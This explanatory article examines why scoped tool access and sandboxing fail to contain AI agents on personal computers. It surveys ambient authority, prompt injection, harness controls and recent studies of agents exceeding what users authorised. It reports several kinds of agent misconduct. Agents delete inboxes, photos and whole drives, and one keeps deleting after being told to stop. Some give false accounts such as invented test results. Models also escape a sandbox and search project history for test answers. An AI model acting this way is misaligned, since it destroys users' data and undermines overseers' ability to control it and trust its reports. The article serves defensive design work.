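# Sandboxing AI agents on a personal computer and why scoped tool access keeps failing

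## How an agent acts on a personal computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. On a personal computer, the actions can include reading and changing files, running programs, sending mail and opening web pages. Sandboxing enforces a boundary around the code the agent runs, so that the code can access only certain files, programs and network addresses. Scoped tool access, the simpler idea that most people start from, means giving the agent only the tools for one job. With either approach, people often find that the agent can still do things they meant to prevent. This is largely because of how personal computers grant permissions, a problem older than language models.

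A user can say in one sentence that an assistant should only handle email, or that it should open web pages only when asked. The *scope* of a task is the set of actions the user means to allow. The agent's *reach* is everything it can in fact read, change or cause to happen. When reach is wider than scope, only the model's choice of action at each step keeps the agent within scope.

### The agent loop

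A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. A second program, the *harness*, carries out the actions described in that text and applies any rules about them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

Suppose the first user asks the email assistant whether the landlord has replied about the boiler. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a definition of each *tool* (an operation that the harness offers the model, such as searching mail), some facts about the computer, and the user's question. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call might search the user's mail for the landlord's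 name. The harness reads the call, checks it against its rules, runs it, and appends the output to the prompt. Then it sends the longer prompt to the model, whose next call may open one of the messages that the search found. These steps repeat until the model returns an answer instead of a call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

The harness can refuse a tool call after the agent makes it and before it runs. If the call starts another program, the harness does not check that program's own actions. This hardly matters for a mail search, but it matters a great deal for a *shell*, the tool that runs arbitrary text commands on the computer, because the harness can check only the text of the command, not what the program does once it is running.

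The model's only information about the task is what the prompt contains. The user's instructions, the tool definitions and a stranger's email all end up as text in the same list. When the list grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) calls this a sensitive operation because errors or planted text can survive it and steer the agent later. The shortening may also reduce a limit the user typed an hour ago to a vague phrase.

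The loop can also start without the user. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent for people's own computers, and three of its relatives. These agents wait for events, which can be typed requests, incoming messages or scheduled triggers. An email assistant that starts when mail arrives begins with text that someone else wrote. Saying that an agent acts "only when asked" is therefore incomplete without specifying who asks.

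### Whose rights the agent uses

The harness is an ordinary program that the user started. On Windows, macOS and Linux, such a program normally gets all the rights of the user's account. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the entity to which a system grants rights a *principal*. On a personal computer, the principal is the user's account. The operating system has no separate principal for the assistant while it is handling email. When the harness, or any program it launches, tries to open a file, the system opens it if the account has permission.

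Security researchers call this *ambient authority*. A program only has to name a resource and an operation, and the permission comes from the environment it runs in. The request doesn't show why the user granted the permission or for which task. There are partial exceptions. For example, macOS asks the user before an application first enters the Documents folder, but the answer then applies to whatever the application does there.

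The opposite ideal is *least privilege*, a design principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper that gives every program and user only the rights the job requires. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents. An add-on that reports the weather should have no access to private email, and one that fills in spreadsheets should not have an unrestricted shell. Phones come closer to this than personal computers because a phone app declares its permissions in advance and the user grants them.

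An app's developer knows what the app is for, but nobody knows an agent's job until the user types it, which makes it harder to set the agent's permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose the right to write. Wiping the agent's context and working out a new set of rights would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the context means deriving the new rights while untrusted text is still in it, which Christodorescu and colleagues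 treat as an open research problem.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts, with inessential details changed, an incident from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

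The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. It could not refuse to write to all other directories, because users had good reasons to write to them, or even to just the system directory, because some people could legitimately write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" by Hardy's last count.

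Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file can't pass that file to the compiler as the output file.

Personal computers mostly kept names and ambient authority instead, and agents inherit both. A message might ask the email assistant to attach last year's tax return to its reply. The sender cannot open that file, but the assistant may well be able to because it runs with the user's rights. The sender only has to supply the file name.

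### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means instructions that serve someone other than the user and reach the model through content it reads or a prompt the user pastes in. The term dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, which receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can reduce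 the risk but should not expect to remove it. Pasted prompts are even harder to catch because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, a defence that checks for departures from the user's intent detects nothing unusual when the user entered the text.

An agent would not work properly if it refused every instruction in the text it reads during a task. Tool documentation is text that changes what a model does, and an agent summarising one issue may be right to follow a link to another issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from injection by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents mostly lose track of where input came from. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

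David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its rights should drop to the rights of that party. The rule is appealingly simple, but it severely limits what an agent can do. A stranger has no right to send mail in the user's name, so an email assistant that followed the rule strictly could read a stranger's message but couldn't answer it without the user's help.

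### Scope and reach in the two examples

Even an email assistant with only mail tools can reach years of correspondence and the password-reset links sent for the user's other accounts. Some email tasks also need access beyond the mailbox. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary as a text file. Most people would call that an email task, but it needs permission to write to the disk, which could cover one file or the whole disk. If the user grants that permission by switching on the shell, the agent can do roughly whatever the user's account can do and is no longer limited to email.

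The second user's assistant may use the web only after the user asks. A harness could withhold its page-opening tool until then, but that alone might not keep the assistant offline, even though the user might reasonably think so. Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that limiting the page-fetching tool does not prevent network access, because an agent with a shell can run other programs that reach the web. Once the user does ask, the agent may get more access than the request requires. If the tool controls the user's everyday browser, a request to open one page also gives the agent access to every site where the user is logged in.

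Agents have caused harm on users' machines both with and without an attacker involved. Even without an attacker, a model that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish the job. If that way goes beyond what the user authorised, the model has taken an *out-of-scope action*.

### Four kinds of control

People who say they have "told the agent to stick to email" may have done any of four quite different things.

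| Control | Who enforces it | Can the model disregard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nobody outside the model | Yes |
| Rule on tools | The harness | No, for calls that match the rule; other routes stay open |
| Approval prompt | The harness stops and the user decides | No, but the user may say yes |
| Sandbox | Usually the operating system | No, for code inside it; tools outside it are unaffected |

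An instruction is a sentence in the prompt, or in a file that the harness adds to the prompt. Anthropic states that instructions in Claude Code shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. They are still worth writing, because a cooperative model cannot follow a preference that nobody has stated. But they are a weak barrier against attackers. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that when a guard correctly refuses 99 times in 100, an attacker can search for the one time it fails.

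The harness applies tool rules before a call runs. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a rule that denies a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. The model cannot override these decisions, but a rule stops only what it matches. Shell command rules match text, and a differently worded command can run the same program, so Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

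An *approval prompt* requires the user to approve an action before it runs, and the model cannot skip it. How much it protects depends on whether the user understands the prompts and keeps reading them after seeing many. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a standing allow rule. OpenClaw's developers describe command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, and in the default set-up for a single trusted user, commands run on the computer without approval prompts.

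A sandbox works below the harness, usually through the operating system, so it also restricts the programs that a shell command starts. OpenAI says that in Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. An approval can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges this for Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run without it.

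The sandbox also covers less than users tend to think. Codex does not sandbox tools from *MCP servers*, add-on programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol; according to Bolin, those tools must enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start, but only the harness's rules restrict the built-in tool for reading files. The University of Vermont cautions its Claude Code users that a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other. For the email assistant, a tight sandbox around the shell can keep a script from accessing the tax return, but if the mail tool runs outside that sandbox, it will still send whatever the model writes in the message.

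## What has gone wrong on users' machines

Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It traces failures to the user, the model and outside attackers.

### Three sources of risk

*User misuse* includes carelessness as well as malice. A user may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check, or have it run a destructive command without understanding what it does. *Model misbehaviour* is a harmful action that nobody asked for. *External attackers* work through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses. They may use prompt injection, or attack the harness as they would any other program.

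A stronger model is less likely than a weak one to misread a situation and make an obvious mistake, but it is better at finding routes to its goal that nobody thought to forbid, so its misbehaviour is not necessarily less dangerous. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

The sources overlap. Someone who pastes a stranger's prompt into an agent is both a careless user and an attacker's victim. Different sources can also cause the same damage. A password file can leave the computer because the user was careless, because the model sent it as a step toward completing a task, or because an attacker planted an instruction. Anthropic therefore argues for limits that don't depend on the cause. For example, code in a sandbox can't leak a password that never enters the sandbox.

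### An inbox, a photo folder and a hard drive

Summer Yue works at Meta on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she pointed OpenClaw at her real inbox, after the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. But the agent could already delete mail, and Yue's screenshot shows it running mail commands through a shell and clearing out old messages in bulk. In three minutes she sent four messages, first asking what it was doing and then ordering it to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

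It isn't clear how much email Meta's safety director lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026) says in Fortune that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. A comment in one of the agent's commands mentions moving mail to the trash, so some of it may have been recoverable.

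About two weeks earlier, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, which draws on his posts, he gave it permission to delete temporary Office files, but it instead deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had treated the photo folder as a separate, empty one. Files deleted from the command line skip the Trash, and Davidov couldn't recover the photos with Time Machine (the Mac's backup system) or ordinary recovery tools. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photos back.

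Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user shares with it. Nothing in Davidov's account suggests that the agent escaped the virtual machine. The photos were apparently among the files he had shared, and the restriction to deleting only temporary files was just stated in a conversation. The account is his own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation.

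In March 2026 a Codex agent deleted more than 370 GB from a user's computer, including personal files, installed programs and other projects. The user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes adding one project folder to the app and expecting the agent to stay inside it. The user had also switched on Full Access mode, which turned the sandbox off, so that the agent could work freely on the project. Choosing a folder told the agent where to work, but did not stop it from deleting files elsewhere while Full Access was on.

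About ten other people replied with similar stories. One had turned on Full Access because the sandbox interfered with creating files. Another was using the default permissions and saw a sandbox error just before the deletions began, so Full Access can't explain every case. A user with complete backups lost no data but spent about six hours restoring files. OpenAI's staff escalated the thread and advised caution with Full Access.

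More deletions followed in July with a newer model, GPT-5.6. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac, and that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a running service. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, as saying that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, the agent had been running with full access, without a sandbox and without automatic review of its actions. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder so that it could use a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. That would explain the loss of Shumer's files, but it doesn't obviously explain the loss of a production database, which would not normally be in someone's home folder.

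### What 290 reports have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The paper was written for SOSP, an academic conference on operating systems. Its set includes the March thread but not the inbox or the family photos, and it excludes duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the reports, 205 are issues filed on GitHub, and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). They cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 reports, Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37.

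The reports consist of 158 *incidents*, in which somebody suffered confirmed harm; 49 *exploits*, in which somebody demonstrated a working attack; and 83 *weaknesses*, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant detail.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In 42% of the reports, some of the harm affected system files, personal files, or stored passwords and keys outside the agent's project. Agents often have a good reason to access files outside the project, because programs keep their settings in the user's home folder and installers write to shared locations. This makes it hard to forbid all such access.

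The damage was permanent in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. It took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to undo in 31%.

In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. An agent's report that a task went well is therefore poor evidence that it did. Users were much better at noticing the harm, and 83% did so immediately, though generally after it was done.

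Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports. A report can have several, so the counts overlap.

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A safeguard failed | 147 |
| | Fixed rules too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Approved everything automatically | 80 |
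| | Approval prompt did not show what would happen | 31 |

When the model acted wrongly, it had most often misunderstood the job. In 76 reports, it pursued a different goal from the user's. One agent, told to archive files, deleted years of teaching resources. In 50 reports, it understood the job but did too much. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In another 27, the agent used a tool incorrectly. One agent wiped a whole drive because of misplaced quotation marks in a command.

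Prompt injection appears in only 21 reports, about 7% of the total, although security researchers write about it more than any other danger. Attacks may be underreported, since a person whose keys have been stolen may never find out. Still, a limit designed only to keep out hostile text would miss most of what users have complained about.

Zhong and colleagues counted the harness as a cause more often than any other, including it when its safeguards let harm through or its rules did not suit the work. The most common failure, in 77 reports, was that a rule on the built-in file tools did not cover the shell. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. In 41, the sandbox blocked legitimate work while leaving files inside it exposed.

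The 290 reports also include complaints about too much restriction, which partly explains the high count. Some sandboxes blocked test programs, and some approval prompts kept returning after the user had chosen to always allow the action. Zhong and colleagues include these complaints because strict limits can indirectly lead to harm. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The same thing seems to have happened to the Codex user who turned on Full Access to get round a sandbox.

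In this study, users contributed to incidents almost entirely through how they handled approvals. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The study's user category is narrower than Anthropic's "user misuse" because it excludes people who asked for the damage. "User error" is also a somewhat unfair label, since even a careful user has little to go on when an approval prompt shows a routine-looking command that runs a hidden script.

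### Instructions the agent ignored or lost

Of the 56 reports in which the agent did not follow its instructions, 38 involve instructions that it ignored and 28 involve instructions that had dropped out of its context, the text the model works from, so at least ten involve both. In either case the user sees the agent do what it was told not to do, but the causes are different, and a better model would help with only one of them.

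A model can break an instruction that is still in its context. One agent permanently deleted three days of set-aside work despite a written rule against the command it used. It said afterwards that it gets focused on the problem and skips "the step of checking the rules". That explanation may not be accurate, since a model produces a plausible account of its mistake in the same way it produces any other text. A subscriber with a 400-line rules file reported that the model repeatedly read the rules, acknowledged them and then broke them. More capable models may well follow rules more reliably.

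An agent can lose an instruction through *compaction*, in which the harness shortens a prompt that has grown too long. Each email or file the agent opens adds to the prompt, and the user's limit may be one short sentence among hundreds of messages. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this, because even a model that follows instructions perfectly can't follow one that the shortened prompt leaves out.

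Yue believes this is what happened to her. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. That would also explain why weeks of testing gave no warning, since the small inbox may never have filled the available space and triggered compaction. She was not entirely sure, though. Before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

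Compaction does not explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. She sent those messages during the deletions, so they were not part of the old conversation that the harness had shortened. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on. Windows Central quotes the agent's apology, in which it said it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. Saving the rule outside the conversation may help it survive the next compaction, but it is still just text, and the agent can still delete mail.

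Standing rules files have a similar weakness. Claude Code reads a project's rules from a file that the user writes once, so the rules should hold through a long conversation, but one report in the study describes it disregarding the file's restrictions after compaction. It then copied changes from the wrong branches and rewrote the project's history. Another report describes the rules having less effect as a long session filled the available space. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reports that it deleted files across the whole drive, although the earlier conversation had limited the work to certain journal folders. An outside observer can't easily tell whether the agent ignored that limit or lost it.

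### What the reports cannot show

This evidence doesn't show how likely an agent is to cause harm in a given session. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents have millions of users, and nobody has counted the sessions that ended without trouble. The 158 incidents could be a tiny share of all sessions. They are surely also a small share of the harm, because most people who lose an afternoon's work don't report it publicly.

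The reports are self-selected, so they are an unreliable guide to which harms are most common and which products are safest. People notice a wiped drive and post about it, but they can easily miss a copied password because the original stays in place. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness is known, the user never noticed the harm, and security researchers made the case public. Deletions outnumber leaks by more than two to one in the reports, but this is weak evidence that deletions are more common. The 97 reports for Claude Code and 28 for Copilot don't show that Copilot is safer, because the gap may reflect how many people use each product, how much they let it do, or whether they report problems in public.

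Many accounts are also hard to check. The Codex user who lost 370 GB could not send OpenAI the app's records, because the deletion had apparently removed those too. The study's labels involve some judgement. Zhong and colleagues worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

For a user who wants an assistant limited to email, the bigger gap is that the study covers files and mostly coding agents. Yue's deleted mail, a message sent to the wrong person and a purchase made on a website would all fall outside it. An email assistant can also misunderstand a request or lose an instruction, so the study's types of failure probably still apply. Its percentages probably don't, because a developer's project often has a saved history to restore from, while few people keep a second copy of their mailbox.

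There is no reliable figure for how likely these failures are, so it makes more sense to start with the possible damage, which the user can work out from what the agent can reach. That means checking whether each thing could be recovered. Mail in a trash folder can usually be restored, but a sent message generally can't be recalled, and a leaked password can't be made secret again. Some of these losses are also easy to prevent. Yue wanted suggestions about what to delete, and an agent can make those without permission to delete mail.

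## Stating the limit so that software can enforce it

A program can't enforce "only handle my email" as written. The instruction doesn't say which messages the assistant may read, and most mailboxes hold bank statements and medical letters as well as everyday notes. "Handle" could mean sort, draft or send. The instruction also doesn't say whether the assistant may save an attachment, which creates a file on the disk, or open a link, which is web browsing. Two people could type the same sentence and want different answers to these questions.

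### From a sentence to a table

A program can enforce a rule that names a resource, an operation and a condition it can check. Take an invented user who wants help with correspondence but wants to decide what goes out. The sentence might become this table:

| Resource | Operation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Search and read | In the inbox, received in the last 90 days |
| Messages | Archive | The user ticked the message in a list |
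| Messages | Delete | Never |
| Drafts | Write and edit | Always |
| Outgoing mail | Send | Only to people already in the conversation, after the user approves the exact text |
| Attachments | Read | On any message the assistant may read |
| Attachments | Save | Only to one folder set aside for them |
| Files on the computer | Attach to a message | The user picked the file for that message |
| Links | Open | Never |

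The assistant may do only what the table permits, which makes the table an *allowlist*. The "never" rows are there only for human readers. Under these rules, a stranger who asked for last year's tax return would not get it, because the user hadn't picked that file.

Every condition in the table is something a program can look up, such as a folder, a date, an address or a ticked box. "Only mail about the boiler" would not work as a condition because a model would have to judge whether each message qualified, and the limit would again depend on the model's choice.

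The right table also changes with the task. *SkillScope* (2026) points this out for skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task.

### What agents do when nobody states the limit

Writing such a table is tedious, and a good assistant might be expected to work out most of it from context. Overeager-Bench, published in May 2026, tests how well coding agents do this. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds login keys. In slightly simplified symbols, an action *op* is overeager when

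op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

Here A is the set of actions the user authorised, W(op) is everything the action op changes, R(op) is everything it reads, and S is the list of sensitive places. ∅ is the empty set, so the part in brackets means "the action changed something, or it read something sensitive". By this definition, an agent that plans to delete a file but doesn't do it has not been overeager.

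The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and its roughly 7,500 runs cover four products and six models. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last is an old settings file with the only copy of a database password. Three of the four products deleted the settings file. Nobody attacks the agent in these scenarios, and every task can be finished without overstepping.

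Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. When they removed that paragraph, the share of overeager runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with the Chinese model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand, and a repeat with another model gave 6.6%, compared with 21.1% in the first run. In the larger set, which varied the wording, files and traps at random, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Qu and colleagues treated the effect mainly as a measurement problem, because a benchmark that states the limit no longer tests whether an agent can infer it. For a user, the effect is fairly good news, since stating the limit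 takes only a paragraph.

The choice of harness made a larger difference:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three were more permissive, with overeager rates between 5.4% and 27.7%. OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks, against 70% to 74% for the others, so its low rates did not come from doing less of the work. The overeager rates are probably somewhat overestimated. The runs were judged by fixed rules, and when a person rechecked 50 of them, about a quarter of those flagged as overeager were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

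Newer models still overstep. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The paper opens with a less harmful version of Yue's story. A user called Emily asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes a few promotions while making the list. Emily loses nothing she wanted, but she had asked only for suggestions.

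This test deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, and agents overstepped at similar rates in all three harnesses, from 18.1% to 19.7%. One of the three was OpenHands, which suggests that its low rates in Overeager-Bench came from stopping to ask rather than from another feature of the program. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, although the study did not randomly assign agents to ask or stay silent.

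Some overstepping is hard to blame on the agent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. When the request named its target, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of requests. When it gave only a broad range, the rate was 31% to 75%, depending on the agent. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

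Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain person and a certain component. Such a statement is much like a row of the email table. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, and 94% of Claude Code's tasks ended in the correct state, up from 25%. Automatic permission checkers, which are models that approve or block actions in the user's place, wrongly approved 8% to 26% of the 132 actions that had broken unstated rules, down from 67% to 92%.

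These results are impressive, but the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they had no gaps. An ordinary user's statement would have gaps, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete statements. Stating the limits can also make models too cautious. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs authorised requests with unauthorised ones that look identical unless the model knows where they came from. Models given that information refused about 91% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58% of the authorised ones.

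A limit stated in the prompt is still an instruction, so an agent can ignore it, or can lose it when the harness shortens the conversation. Turning the limit into a rule that the harness enforces requires knowing more precisely what the task needs.

### Counting the tools a task needs

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents go beyond what a task needs. For each request, the paper identifies the smallest set of tools that would answer it, taking the user's words literally. The *scope inflation ratio* is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number in that set.

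Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find the landlord's latest message about the boiler and, if Tuesday is free, draft a reply accepting the visit. The task needs three tools: one to search mail, one to read the calendar and one to write a draft. If the assistant also lists the user's contacts, opens the sent folder and reads the mail filters, it has called six tools. The ratio of tools called to tools needed is 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0.

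Suppose the assistant searches the mail, lists the contacts and writes the draft, but never looks at the calendar. It has called three tools for a job that needs three, so the ratio is a seemingly perfect 1.0. But it has read contacts it did not need and accepted a visit without checking whether the user is free. Its *recall*, the share of needed tools that it called, is only 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. In the six-tool run, recall was 1.0 because the agent called every tool it needed. The agent has called exactly the tools it needed only when both the ratio and recall are 1.0.

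OverAct has 720 requests in eight areas of private life, with six tools in each area. All seven models tested called too many tools, with average ratios from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio is partly misleading because its recall was only 0.80, the worst of the seven. Ratios were lowest for email and calendar tasks (1.27) and highest for smart-home tasks (2.37).

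The wording of the request mattered most. The benchmark includes precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all of which need the same tools. The ratio was close to 1.0 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. Because the literal standard is strict and some users might welcome the extra help, annotators judged 340 of the extra calls as if they had made the requests themselves. They did not want 71% of the calls and actively wanted 12%. For vague requests, the wanted share rose to about 16%.

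One possible explanation is that models treat a missing answer as worse than an unnecessary look at private data. If *m* is the penalty for failing to call a needed tool and *e* is the penalty for an unnecessary call, the best policy is to call any tool whose chance of being needed exceeds e ÷ (m + e). If *m* is four times *e*, the threshold is one in five, and a vague request can put several tools above it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of the pattern and do not claim to have found the calculation inside a model.

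They also tried several remedies in the prompt. Telling the agent to do only what the user asked lowered the average ratio from 1.72 to 1.42. Telling it to ask when a request was unclear lowered the ratio to 1.09 but cut recall to 0.74. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method because the agent's questions were never answered in the test. Asking the agent to justify each call made results worse unless it also had to remove the calls it couldn't justify.

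The best remedy was an exact list of permitted tools, with a ratio of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95. But whoever writes that list has to know which tools the task needs. When the list included spare tools, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number of spares. A user who leaves a few more tools on just in case should therefore expect the agent to use them.

A list of tools is also a coarse limit. OverAct does not check what the agent asks each tool to do, so a search for the landlord's name and a search through ten years of medical letters each count as one call to the same tool.

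### Turning a request into permissions

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an access-control system for agents, sets permissions on the data itself. It represents each application's data as a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission combines an action with a place in the tree and covers everything below that place, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. A mail application could use folders, conversations and messages in the same way.

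Suppose the user has granted permission to read June's calendar events, and the agent asks for events from 28 June to 3 July. AC4A intercepts the call before it runs. A function supplied by the calendar determines that the call needs permission to read June and July. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted, which leaves July, so it refuses the call and shows the user the missing permission. It also refuses if the agent tries to add an event on 29 June, since permission to read does not include permission to create.

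The user can choose these permissions by hand or type a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", from which a model drafts a permission for the user to review. If the agent is refused access, it can ask the user for it, look for a way to do the task without the data, or propose a permission and wait for approval. In a fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, a model grants any missing permissions. They warn that this mode offers no security beyond a log.

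Sharma and Grossman's evidence for AC4A is two demonstrations. In one, AC4A protects the history of a noughts-and-crosses game. In the other, an agent books a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet, and AC4A blocks each step until the user grants permission for it. This shows that AC4A can work with real applications. Sharma and Grossman did not measure how often it blocks legitimate work, how much it slows an agent down or whether ordinary users choose sensible permissions.

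The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the functions that map each call to the data it touches. AC4A relies on these functions being correct, so if the calendar's function lists only January for a call that also reads February, the agent gets February as well. For web pages, someone must list the parts that hold protected data, and AC4A leaves unlisted parts visible. Sharma and Grossman wrote such a list for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it.

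Permissions in AC4A also last until the user removes them. An agent with permission to change one appointment could later delete another appointment scheduled for the same day, because the usual "write" action covers both changes and deletions. An application can define deletion as a separate action, as the email table does.

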